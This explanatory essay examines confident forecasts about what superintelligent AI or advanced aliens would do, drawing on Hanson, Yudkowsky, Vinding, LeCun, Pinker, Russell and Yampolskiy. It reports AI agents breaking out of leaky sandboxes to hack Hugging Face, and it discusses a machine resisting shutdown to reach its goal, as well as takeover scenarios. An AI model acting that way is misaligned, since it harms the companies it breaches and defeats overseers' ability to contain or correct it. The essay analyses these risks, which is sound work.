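# Judging confident claims about what aliens or superintelligent AI would do

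## The argument and where it came from

People debating the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often forecast what a far more intelligent agent would do. These forecasts usually concern a *superintelligence*, meaning a system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that can only play chess would not qualify, even if it beat everyone. Some people confidently claim that a superintelligence would have no reason to harm us, and others are equally confident that it would kill us all. Critics reply that a less intelligent reasoner cannot reliably predict a much more intelligent one. Critics also give this reply to people who claim to know how an alien civilisation, perhaps millions of years older than ours, would behave.

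Many claims in both debates are *dismissive forecasts*. The forecaster confidently predicts that a much more capable agent will not do some harmful or surprising thing, then uses that prediction to dismiss the possibility.

### From UFOs to AI

The exchange that joined the two subjects began in June 2021 with a blog post by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson wanted to estimate a prior for the hypothesis that some UFOs (unidentified flying objects) are alien craft. A *prior* is the probability given to a hypothesis before looking at the evidence for it. A doctor who knows that one in a thousand people of a patient's age has some disease starts with a prior of one in a thousand, before any test. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, such as the chance that a person with the disease tests positive. Hanson sorted the explanations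 of UFO reports into error, hoax, secret human organisations and aliens. He thought a full analysis would need a prior and a likelihood for each, eight numbers in all, but he estimated only the prior for aliens.

That number depends on a story in which life arose long ago in a rare place, and drifting rock carried it to the cluster of young stars that included the Sun. One of the Sun's sibling stars produced an advanced civilisation well before Earth did. That civilisation chose not to spread and remake its surroundings, and it sent someone here to make sure we wouldn't either. While the visitors wait, they cause or allow the kind of encounters UFO witnesses report, in which they are somewhat evasive but neither hide completely nor announce themselves.

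Many readers doubted the last step, to which Hanson had given a one-in-ten chance, because they could think of no goal that a half-visible presence would serve well. On 10 June he added an answer to the post. He pointed out that human societies fight wars and stop having children, at a cost to the society as a whole, and that individuals do things that look pointless until you consider what they are trying to signal to others. People who struggle to explain even that much, he argued, should not feel "very confident in predicting detailed behaviors of a completely alien civilization". He also guessed at a motive, though his answer did not depend on it. He suggested that the visitors want us to realize gradually how powerful they are, without frightening us into hostility.

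Hanson was not claiming that aliens are here. His friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan wrote in Econlib's *Alien Bet* that Hanson doubts it, while Caplan is virtually sure they are not. In a bet they made in 2021, Hanson paid Caplan $10 at once, and Caplan owes him $10,000, growing by 5% a year, if Caplan ever becomes convinced that aliens have visited Earth in their lifetimes. Hanson's side is a good one for anybody who puts the chance of that above roughly one in a thousand, even if they fully expect to lose the $10.

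Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, took the confident side. He bet $150,000 against $1,000 that no past UFO sighting would turn out, within five years, to have an origin that overturns our picture of the world. He wrote that his model of the world "confidently says no to alien UFOs". The statement explaining his bet very probably dates from between 19 July 2023, the bet's cutoff for sightings, and 9 August, by which time a blogger had reposted much of it as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023).

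He argued that known physics permits surveillance robots about a micron across, so visitors who had crossed interstellar space and then kept out of sight would not need to fly around in large vehicles. He expected such travellers to have been superintelligent for a long time, and he considered what they might want. If they wanted to hide, they would hide successfully. If they wanted to help Earth and did not care about hiding, people would not be dying of cancer. If they wanted neither, they would have harvested the Solar System for matter and energy. He also rejected Hanson's suggestion about status, because beings with that much power who wanted to impress us would have far better methods than spreading disreputable UFO stories.

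Yudkowsky professed "enormously wide uncertainty" about the psychology of aliens. He argued that this uncertainty hardly matters here, because the overwhelming majority of possible minds would not cross interstellar space, hide on arrival and then occasionally show themselves in giant craft. He concluded that readers could "approximately leave that possibility out" of their thinking, which makes his argument a dismissive forecast and not just a low estimate.

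The philosopher Magnus Vinding answered him point by point. In *Why UFOs matter*, Vinding recalls dismissing the subject for years, until a post by Hanson in late April 2023 made him look again. By July 2023 he had written *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, where he says he once planned a short book arguing that humans will never encounter intelligent extraterrestrial life. *Near aliens* are advanced aliens on or around Earth, and Vinding thinks they would most plausibly be artificial or otherwise redesigned far beyond their original form. He found three reasons someone might be nearly certain that there are none: the prior probability is extremely low, the journey is technologically impossible, or what we see doesn't match what we should see if they were here.

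His reply to Yudkowsky came later, in about the middle of 2024 or after. It cites his essay "Silent cosmic rulers", which is listed about a month before his e-book *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures* (1 August 2024) on the *Extraterrestrial intelligence* topic page of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

Vinding's main complaint was that Yudkowsky had assumed, without defending it, that near aliens would want to be as small and as hidden as possible. He offered other motives:

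- They might show themselves now and then to test our reactions, as biologists do with animals.
- They might be getting us used to their presence, as field researchers do with wild primates.
- They might break cover to prevent a nuclear war, because a war would spoil their chance to learn how young civilisations develop.

A civilisation with any of these motives might generally prefer to hide but make exceptions. Vinding thought this at least as plausible as total concealment. He did not accept that aliens who wanted neither to help us nor to hide from us would have stripped the Solar System. They might be hiding from other civilisations, or staying small for fear that expansion would lead to internal conflict. He also doubted the technological claim, since larger craft might carry more computing power or manoeuvre better. Finally, he complained that Yudkowsky had ignored what we can already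 infer from our own survival about any aliens nearby, a point about selection effects that needs separate treatment.

He argued that Yudkowsky's reasons do not justify leaving out the possibility that aliens explain UFOs. He did not argue that aliens are the best explanation, and he gave none of these motives a high prior. He also quoted Hanson's line from 2021 and added in parentheses that people bring up related points and memes when they discuss AI risk, such as the mock headline "BREAKING: 100 IQ Man Confidently Declares What a 1 Billion IQ AI Will Do."

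The second number has no literal meaning, since an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. The joke is about the *capability gap*, the difference between forecaster and agent in the ability to predict events and choose effective actions. A dog in the back of a car cannot work out that the trip ends in a vaccination, or why anyone would want that. The headline leaves out what the man declares, and the joke works equally well whether he promises that the AI will be harmless or announces that it will kill everybody.

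The objection about aliens has since reached academic philosophy. In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) responds to the common argument that no civilisation would come all the way to Earth only to hide from us. He replies that this argument does not consider all possible alien motives or means. Lane's broader aim is to end the academic taboo on the subject. He also holds that recent biology makes it improbable that complex life is rare in the Galaxy, but his reply about motives does not depend on this. The dispute about motives would be worth having even if nobody had ever reported a UFO, and this report takes no position on whether any UFO is an alien craft. That question depends on sightings, radar records, testimony, biology and astronomy.

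### The argument in premises

Without the aliens and the joke, the reasoning that Hanson, Vinding and the meme share comes to three premises and a conclusion:

1. A forecaster claims, with high confidence, that agent A will not do X.
2. Whether A does X depends on A's goals, or on which means A chooses to reach them.
3. The forecaster cannot reliably know the goals or the choices of an agent much more capable than herself.
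4. So her high confidence that A will not do X is unjustified.

The second premise points to a forecast's *motive premise*, which is the assumption about what an agent wants on which the forecast of its behaviour depends. Forecasters often leave this assumption unstated. A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, as a collector may want rare stamps. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal, as the collector wants money to buy the stamps. A forecaster might be wrong about A's terminal goals, or be right about those but miss the instrumental goals that follow from them. Yudkowsky's remark about harvesting the Solar System is a claim about an instrumental goal, since matter and energy are useful for many purposes. Vinding's counter-proposal, that aliens might gather information, is also about an instrumental goal. He thinks that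 knowing how civilisations develop would serve many different goals too, and that harvesting the Solar System would destroy what the aliens came to study.

Assumptions about motives are easy to miss because they can enter a calculation at different points. Hanson put the behaviour of his half-visible visitors into the prior, as the last step in his story. Vinding, in his essay on near aliens, put much the same behaviour into the likelihood, by asking how probable our observations would be if aliens were here. Either way, the result depends on a guess about what beings very unlike us would want.

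The second premise doesn't apply to some forecasts. If A cannot do X, A's wishes make no difference. For example, "No alien craft travels faster than light" is a claim about physics and can be disputed only on those grounds. This is why Vinding was right to list technological impossibility separately. Yudkowsky's statement mixes the two kinds of claim. Physics and chemistry determine whether tiny surveillance robots are possible, but the claim that visitors would therefore use nothing larger also requires an assumption about their goals.

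The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is not true of every case. A forecaster may have good evidence about A's goals because she has watched A for a long time or helped to build it. She may also be able to predict that A will get what she knows it wants without being able to predict its particular moves, a situation that AI theorists call *Vingean uncertainty* after the novelist Vernor Vinge. And if nearly every goal A could have leads to the same forecast, she does not need to know which one it has. Yudkowsky argued in this last way, which is respectable and is not refuted by pointing out that aliens are mysterious. To answer him, Vinding had to produce goals that lead to different forecasts, as he did, and ask whether such goals are really so few.

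A little arithmetic shows what is at stake between them. Write g for a goal that A might have. The probability that A does X is a sum over all such goals:

P(A does X) = Σ P(g) × P(A does X, given g)

Someone who puts the total probability of X at one in a thousand must believe that the goals that would lead A to do X have almost no weight, even taken together. Suppose a critic names twenty such goals, each with only a 0.5% chance of being A's actual goal, and each of which would lead to X half the time. Each looks negligible alone, but together they contribute 5%. That is far too large a chance to ignore, though it still means that A will almost certainly not do X. Vinding made the same point in words when he asked readers to consider the full class of motives for occasional visibility, including those that nobody has thought of.

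So the argument removes a reason for near-certainty, but it does not support "X is likely". Hanson overlooked this when he called his last step relatively likely because we should not expect to predict the detailed behaviour of strange civilisations. A commenter on his post correctly objected that having no idea moves you towards 50% when a question has only two possible answers. When the question is about one particular course of action among a huge number, having no idea should move you towards a very low figure. Not knowing aliens' goals is a reason not to say "practically zero", but it does not justify saying "one in ten".

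The commenter's rule does not prove the other side right, though, because the answer depends on how narrowly one describes the behaviour. Far more possible plans fit "stays hidden, with exceptions" than "shows itself to a few navy pilots in 2004 and then leaves". A forecaster who wants a low probability can get one by adding detail to the description, and someone who wants a higher one can remove detail.

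The four steps work equally well with "will do X" in place of "will not do X" throughout. Anyone who is highly confident that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity should therefore also explain how they know. Yudkowsky is the obvious example, though whether his views on aliens and AI are consistent depends on what he can say about the third premise.

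## Finding the assumption about motive in a forecast

Forecasts about a superintelligence are often one short sentence, such as "It will leave us alone." This combines three claims, about the system's goals (it wants nothing that requires hurting us), its actions (it will pursue those goals in ways that don't hurt us) and the result (we will be fine). The first claim can be true while the other two are false. A gardener might like her neighbour's cat but put down slug pellets to keep her lawn tidy, and the cat might eat them and die. A prediction that the cat would be safe because the gardener likes it would then be wrong, even though it described her goals correctly.

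The first step in judging a forecast is to write out the three claims separately and see which ones the forecaster has given reasons for. In many of the best-known dismissive forecasts about AI, the forecaster argues about the AI's goals and then states the result, with little about the steps between the two.

### "It will have no drives of its own"

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador asked why a sentient AI would want to take over the world, and answered, "It wouldn't." They argued that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and that intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate others, so we tend to assume that intelligence and the drive to dominate belong together. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, LeCun and Zador inferred that these systems have no survival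 instinct and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They added that female Asian elephants, which are among the cleverest animals, cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies. They concluded that even in the worst case, robots would stay under our command.

The motive premise here is that an AI will want only what we tell it to want. Evolution is a fair reason to doubt that a machine would have an innate lust for power, but it explains very little about how the machine would pursue the goals it does have. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out this gap in an online exchange collected as the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If somebody might switch it off on the way, and it can stop them, then stopping them makes the coffee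 more likely to arrive. Staying switched on is therefore an instrumental goal, and the machine needs no survival instinct to pursue it. LeCun answered that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an open-ended objective without adding safeguards. That may be so, but it is a prediction about what engineers will do, and the evolutionary argument doesn't support it.

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker had made much the same case a year earlier in *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science. He wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that a designed mind could as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. This shows that a harmless superintelligence is possible, but not that one is likely. His separation of intelligence from goals is close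 to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. People who fear AI rely on that thesis too, because if a brilliant mind can have a shmoo's goals, it can also have goals that are terrible for us.

Pinker's second argument is hard to reconcile with his first. He considered the worry that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, and called such scenarios self-refuting because working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence. But an AI could understand what the engineers meant without wanting to do it, and Pinker had just warned his readers against confusing beliefs with desires. He did say outright that he wasn't promising a cataclysm would never happen, so his forecast is less absolute than LeCun and Zador's.

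LeCun has not softened his view. In an interview, he said he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them.

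If LeCun is right about that, the agents had only the goals people gave them, and they still broke into another company's systems. He can keep his claim about goals, but he can no longer infer a harmless result from harmless goals. His forecast then depends on his belief that competent engineers can prevent such incidents, which he calls "totally preventable". He may be correct, and one would judge that belief by engineers' record.

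### Forecasts about tools

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, went further than LeCun or Pinker in a June 2023 essay. Fortune (2023) quotes his claim that AI "doesn’t have goals, it doesn’t want to kill you, because it’s not alive". He added that AI will not come alive any more than your toaster will. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) includes the passage where he gives the evolutionary reason and calls the idea that AI would decide to kill us a "profound category error". In January 2026 a16z, the investment firm he co-founded, reissued a 2023 conversation in which he defends the essay.

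Read literally, this forecast is about a tool. We can know that a toaster won't plot against us without understanding its motives, because it has none. If every future AI system also had no motives, the objection that we can't predict a superior mind would not apply.

Andreessen's reason is weak, though. A guided missile is not alive, yet it changes course when its target turns. The forecast depends on whether a system chooses its actions based on their likely results, and a system can do this without being alive, conscious or the product of evolution. (The evidence on how far present AI systems do this comes later.) The toaster comparison also holds only if nobody will build systems that choose actions this way, which is doubtful because companies already sell AI agents on the promise that they will pursue an objective for hours without help.

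*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, relies on a similar picture and calls it "preposterous" that AI systems would decide to exterminate us as a nuisance. Its author, a longtime programmer, sees today's chatbots as the latest step in a long line of programming languages. The article suggests testing the apocalyptic argument by replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible it sounds. But the example that follows is about people using AI to develop vaccines, and how much good people could do with a tool is a separate question from what an agent would do on its own account.

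Other forecasts are about ability, and these can be true of agents as well as tools. In October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction because current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, as Park (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24. He also expected progress to be too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. Speaking to Cerf (2026) in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the machine learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan dismissed "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term and blamed the Hugging Face attack on bad engineering.

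One can check whether a forecast depends on motive by imagining that the system has the worst possible goals and asking whether the forecast changes. LeCun's claim in Seoul still holds under this test because it is about ability, but his 2019 claim does not. The two claims need separate evidence, and the Seoul claim will become outdated sooner because "current AI is not smart enough" applies only to current AI. Anyone who extends it to a superintelligence has to argue that nobody will ever build one, or rely on a claim about motives.

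### "Greater intelligence brings kindness"

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) accepts that an AI might become powerful enough to threaten us. But he predicts that any such AI would also be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence" and so would not set out to exterminate us. He assumes that enough intelligence produces this particular value. He also argues that humanity would have other powerful AIs on its side, which depends on the motives of those allies rather than those of the hostile AI.

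*What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?*, by Majid Rafizadeh, asks whether intelligence at its highest might favour cooperation and the reduction of suffering. Rafizadeh observes that the most intelligent people one meets tend to be among the kindest. Even if that is true, their kindness may come from growing up among other people, depending on them and sharing their emotions. A better comparison for how a superintelligence would treat us is how humans treat much less intelligent animals, and that record includes both wildlife reserves and factory farms. Rafizadeh also mentions Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that engineers may have to build something like maternal instincts into AI, and if they do have to, then intelligence does not produce kindness by itself.

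Human Iterations' *No, no, no. What if we’re not doomed that way?*, a 2019 essay from an anarchist point of view, makes a better argument. It starts with what happens to a mind's values when its picture of the world changes drastically. A person who values "the soul" and then comes to think there are no souls has to work out what, if anything, she valued all along. The essay argues that a mind must handle such upheavals well to do science better than we do, and that minds that handle them well hold their values loosely and keep re-examining them. It concludes that a very capable mind couldn't exempt a silly goal from reflection, so the range of goals it might end up with is narrower than the orthogonality thesis allows.

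This is at least a mechanism, and it might be right. But a dismissive forecast also requires showing that the values such minds settle on are good for us, and that they settle on them before doing anything irreversible. The essay acknowledges that what much smarter beings would value is an open question. It also concedes that humans who reflect a great deal still disagree about ethics, but argues that this doesn't rule out eventual agreement.

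### The dispute over messaging aliens

The same premise has a longer history in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI. SETI is mostly listening for signals, but a few enthusiasts have used powerful radio dishes to send messages to the stars, a practice called METI. Their critics want a broad public discussion before anyone transmits. Sending a message is safe only if whoever receives it is friendly, indifferent or unable to reach us, so both sides had to say what they assumed about alien motives.

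The astronomer Carl Sagan gave one reason to expect aliens to be friendly. According to David Brin's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*, Sagan thought a young technological species must either cure itself of aggression or destroy itself, for example in a nuclear war, so any old civilisation would have cured itself. Brin, a novelist who helped draft guidelines for the field in the 1990s and later resigned from its committees in protest, also recalls that Soviet dogma held advanced aliens to be altruistic and socialist. He writes that Russian and European researchers later dropped the socialism but kept the belief that an advanced race must be harmless.

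Sagan's argument gives some support to a claim about how the members of an old civilisation treat one another, but much less to a claim about how they treat outsiders. A species could avoid destroying itself because one faction conquered all the others, or because its members cooperate closely and detest strangers. In a December 2014 exchange with Brin, Hanson and others, the anthropologist Jerome Barkow wrote in Cato Unbound's *Evolution Won’t Go Away*, "Ancient xenophobes may simply have learned to be very efficient at extermination".

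Barkow was criticizing Hanson in that sentence, but he seems to have misread him. Hanson had written that very advanced aliens would be neither generally friendly nor generally hostile, and would be very good at working out when each attitude served their goals. Barkow took this as the old belief that age brings wisdom. But Hanson claimed that the aliens would choose their actions well and left their goals open, so his description also fits aliens that efficiently exterminate others.

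Barkow also made an assumption about motive. He expected aliens to keep the basic psychology they evolved with, because selection doesn't change what already works and because no species would want its children to be alien to it. He bet that humans in a million years will be better-looking and will still care about sex and status. But Hanson thought that millions of years of adaptation would leave little trace of where a species began. Nobody has a second civilisation to check either view against, and Barkow conceded that he did not know whether our psychology will survive if vastly augmented minds arrive.

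Pessimists also guess at motives. In a 2010 television series, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that advanced aliens might be nomads looking for planets to conquer and colonise, and compared a visit from them to Columbus's arrival in America. That comparison is based on how humans treated other humans when they wanted land and gold. But Hawking was advising caution, so he only needed hostile aliens to be possible. Someone who argues for sending signals because aliens must be friendly needs to be much more certain about their motives. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his contribution, Hanson argues that even a small chance of a hostile civilisation hearing us is enough for the risks of very loud signals to outweigh the benefits.

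Douglas Vakoch, then at the SETI Institute, defended messaging with an argument that mostly avoids assuming a motive. He reasoned that any advanced civilisation nearby would have excellent receivers and would have known about us for decades, so a deliberate message could add no danger. This holds whatever the aliens want, provided that he is right about the receivers, which engineers can debate. But his hope that they are waiting for us to make the first move does assume a motive. So did Alexander Zaitsev, a Russian radio astronomer who has sent messages himself, when he explained the silence of nearby civilisations by calling them cowards who need coaxing, whereas Brin suggested that they might know something we don't.

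### "It would have no use for us"

The remaining group of forecasts assumes indifference. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, Gregory Stock argues that AI does best in a cold vacuum, would prefer space to our wet planet and "has no reason to vie with us" for it. He grants that a superintelligence could easily eliminate humanity if it wanted to. This makes his assumption about motive easy to find, because our safety in his forecast depends entirely on what the system wants.

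Oliver Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, also asks why a machine that found Earth a problem would stay here when the rest of the Solar System is available. He shares the general worry about AI and objects only to people who treat extermination as the obvious outcome. His list of alternatives includes deterring us, manipulating us and making itself impossible to control, so his argument offers little reassurance about harms short of extinction.

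One can accept the premise of indifference and reach the opposite conclusion. In an interview published as The Tribune's *Superintelligent AI may not be ‘evil’*, AI engineer Juan Diego Raimondi said that superintelligent systems wouldn't want anything to do with us, and compared them to people building a road, who have no quarrel with the ants in its path. The road builders' goal is harmless, but what they do to achieve it harms the ants. To answer him, Stock would need to show that a system that prefers space would get there without using much of Earth, where its rockets, factories and power plants would have to stand, at least at first.

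Stock also offers the reverse premise. He says people already work to build data centres and mine rare earths for the machines, and asks why a superintelligence would get rid of such good servants. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* similarly suggests that a true superintelligence might see that it depends on human industry and that destroying us would be self-defeating. The author limits this to "the foreseeable future" and admits to speculating.

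An AI could need us for thirty years, build robots to do our jobs and then find us in its way. The two premises, that an AI will protect us if it needs us and ignore us if it doesn't, leave out this case, so together they don't answer the worry as fully as they seem to. Stock himself imagines something close to this when he sketches how an AI could dispose of humanity by cooperating for a century, until people depend on it for everything, and then switching itself off.

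### "I can think of no reason"

In several of these forecasts, somebody has looked for a reason for a behaviour, found none and concluded that none exists. Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023) paraphrases LeCun as telling the Financial Times in October 2023 that there is no reason why intelligent machines would even try to compete with us. People who dismiss the idea of nearby aliens say that no civilisation would come so far and then only partly hide.

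Philosophers of religion have argued about this inference for decades. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that is burned in a forest fire and dies slowly, alone. He argued that since nobody can think of a good that would justify God in allowing this, there probably isn't one. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that, roughly, failing to see a reason is evidence that there is none only if we would probably see it if it existed. You can look round your kitchen and conclude that it contains no horse, but not that it contains no bacteria, because you couldn't see them anyway. Wykstra thought we were about as likely to grasp God's purposes as a one-month-old baby is to grasp why his parents allow him some pain.

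Probability makes the condition more precise. Write R for "A has a good reason to do X" and N for "the forecaster can think of none". Assume that if no reason exists, she certainly finds none. Then:

P(R, given N) = P(R) × P(N, given R) / [P(R) × P(N, given R) + 1 − P(R)]

Suppose she starts with a 50% chance that a reason exists. If she would spot a real reason 95% of the time, failing to find one lowers the chance to about 5%. If she would spot it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. So Wykstra's "only if" is slightly too strict, because even a poor search is weak evidence, though far too weak to support "no reason whatever". Even if she found a reason for A to do X, that wouldn't settle whether A does it, since A might have better reasons not to.

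You can estimate how well a forecaster has searched for reasons by seeing whether other people quickly find ones she missed. Russell found one that LeCun and Zador had left out, using only the example of a coffee machine. Vinding found several possible motives for occasional visibility that Yudkowsky had not considered. There may also be reasons that nobody can find. In an essay on the hypothesis that aliens keep us in a kind of zoo, the writer J. N. Nielsen argues that any list of alien motives should leave room for "motivations that do not exist for us".

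The usual objection to Wykstra is that his condition rules out too much. The philosopher Bruce Russell compared the belief that God has hidden reasons for allowing suffering with the belief that God, also for hidden reasons, created the world a hundred years ago, complete with fossils and false memories. If our failure to see a reason can never count against the first belief, it's hard to see how it can count against the second, and then we don't know that the Earth is old. Powerful aliens raise the same problem. They might have some unfathomable reason to fake the light from distant stars, and if they did it well, nothing would look different to us. A critic who applied the condition without limits would have to give up astronomy along with Yudkowsky's forecast, and couldn't justify predicting that a superintelligence will want resources, or anything else.

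The condition should therefore apply only where the critic has specific grounds to think that this forecaster couldn't see this agent's reasons for this kind of act. A homeowner who can't see why the plumber is cutting a hole in the ceiling has learned almost nothing, because plumbers know things about pipes that she doesn't. If she can't see why he is carrying her television out to his van, she has learned a good deal, because she knows as much as he does about televisions and theft.

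## What a gap in ability makes unpredictable

The most common argument that a forecaster couldn't see an agent's reasons is that the agent is better than she is at the task. In chess, for example, a strong player may give up a knight for no visible gain, and her opponent sees the reason only ten moves later. Writers on AI often use chess to work out what a weaker mind can foresee about a stronger one, because it has exact rules, a definite result and a numerical scale of ability.

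### Vinge's principle

Early in his career, Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. An author has to come up with every idea a character has, and Vinge could not come up with ideas that only a much cleverer person would have.

According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on the AI reference site Arbital, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Since you can't play that well, you can't always predict its moves.

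This reasoning concerns what a forecaster can work out in time to be useful, with limited outside help. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. That is true in principle, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second without sleeping would need more than six years to retrace one second of its search.

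A gap in ability also doesn't make behavior unpredictable when the domain is too simple. Any adult who knows the basic strategy can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them, and they would understand its moves. But Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, warns that a computer playing tic-tac-toe is also a physical object. If it could turn some of its transistors into a radio and get onto the internet, it could offer a bystander $20,000 to punch you in the face, which you could not have predicted from perfect knowledge of tic-tac-toe.

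A dismissive forecast is a prediction that an agent won't do something, which is much easier to get right than a prediction of what it will do. A chess position typically offers about thirty legal moves, so if you pick one at random and say that Deep Blue won't play it, you will be right about 97% of the time. Forecasters instead rule out moves that look pointless or bad to them, and when a much stronger player makes one of those, it is usually because she has seen something they missed. A beginner who listed moves that Deep Blue would never make would be mostly right, but the moves he was wrong about would tend to be the ones that beat him.

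Unpredictability alone is not a sign of intelligence. A chess player who chooses moves by rolling dice is harder to predict than a grandmaster. Yudkowsky points out that an AI less competent than a human overall may still surprise us because it looks for solutions where we don't.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a proof. He claimed that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know what it ultimately wants. He argued by contradiction, which means assuming the opposite of the conclusion and showing that something impossible follows:

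1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof has to start from the assumption that someone can predict all of the system's decisions, because a person who could predict only some of them could match only those. So even if every step is valid, the proof shows only that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence does. A person might still predict most of it, or the part she cares about.

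Step 2 has the same unstated condition as Vinge's principle, that the prediction arrives in time for someone to make the same decision. Step 3 has bigger problems. A person can match a superintelligence at tic-tac-toe without being its equal overall. You can also predict decisions that you couldn't have come up with yourself. If a superintelligence announced every evening what it would do the next day, and always did it, you could predict its actions perfectly without becoming any more intelligent.

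One could repair the proof by requiring the person to work out the decisions unaided, in time, and in every domain where the superintelligence is better than people. The contradiction then follows, but the result does little more than restate Vinge's principle.

Yampolskiy accepts some of these limits. He wrote in the same paper that statistical predictions could still do better than chance. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed several dozen such theorems, marked this one as not rigorous, and questioned how to define "superhuman". They also acknowledged that the proof doesn't rule out predictions that are imperfect but precise enough, and asked how much predictability would be sufficient. Someone who wants to know whether a system will kill people may not need much, because she doesn't have to predict everything it will do.

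Ability and predictability can also vary separately. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares systems that all succeed on 62.5% of their tasks on average. For some, a simple formula based on one or two features of the task predicts their failures well, while the others' failures follow no simple pattern. The paper argues that, all else being equal, we should prefer the predictable systems. Insurers use the same kind of knowledge to estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. They get it from records of millions of drivers, and no records of superintelligences exist.

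### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

In the 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines that he is in an unfamiliar city and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive at the airport. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, drives and plans well enough, and knows the city.

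Yudkowsky makes the same point about chess. If Kasparov plays a weaker grandmaster, Yudkowsky can't tell their styles of play apart. If asked to guess either player's next move, he would name the move that looked best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. This is a case of Vingean uncertainty, and he can predict the result only because he knows Kasparov is trying to win.

Chess federations use the Elo rating system to measure how confident one should be about the result. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, her expected score is:

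E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. The stronger player's expected score rises to about 0.91 with a gap of 400 points and about 0.99 with a gap of 800. Calculating these scores requires only the players' ratings, not their moves. As the gap grows, the weaker player can predict the winner more reliably, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to guess.

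You can be surer of the result of a chess game than of the moves that produce it, because the rules determine everything that follows from a position but nobody can work it all out. When a much better player makes a move you hadn't considered, you learn that the move is probably better than you thought, so you become more confident that you will lose. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *Expected Creative Surprises* noticed that the reverse happens with an opponent who moves at random. His moves surprise you just as much, but each surprise makes you more confident that you will win. You therefore need some prior belief about the player to interpret a surprising move.

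### When the strong player may want to lose

The Elo formula takes for granted that both players are trying to win. Suppose instead that a brilliant player may have accepted a bribe to lose her next game. Let p be the probability that she is trying to win, and s the probability that she gets the result she is trying for, whichever it is. Leaving out draws, the probability that she wins is:

P(win) = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

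Suppose a chess player succeeds at what she is trying to do 99% of the time, and you think she is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose. Then the chance that she wins is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 50%. Somebody who knew nothing about chess, or about her, could have given the same forecast. In practice, losing to an opponent who wants to win is easier than beating one, but allowing for that barely changes the answer.

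The formula also shows that the more capable an agent is, the more a forecast of the result depends on the motive premise. Suppose a mediocre player gets the result she wants 60% of the time. If you change your estimate that she is trying to win from 10% to 90%, your forecast that she will win rises from 42% to 58%. For the brilliant player, the same change raises the forecast from about 11% to about 89%. For a perfect player, the probability that she wins equals the probability that she wants to.

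So a system's intelligence can't substitute for an argument about its goals. In Pinker's example of the dam, a more intelligent system is less likely to cause a flood by accident. But if its only goal concerns the water level and the town is in the way, greater intelligence makes a flood more likely, because the system is better at achieving that goal.

A beginner who sees a strong chess player give up a rook can't tell whether she is setting a trap or throwing the game, though a spectator of her own strength might. The gap in ability may therefore hide evidence about her goals as well as her plans. Game theorists have found a related limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy report that, without further assumptions, nobody can predict how even perfectly rational players will behave in games where they are unsure what their opponents stand to gain.

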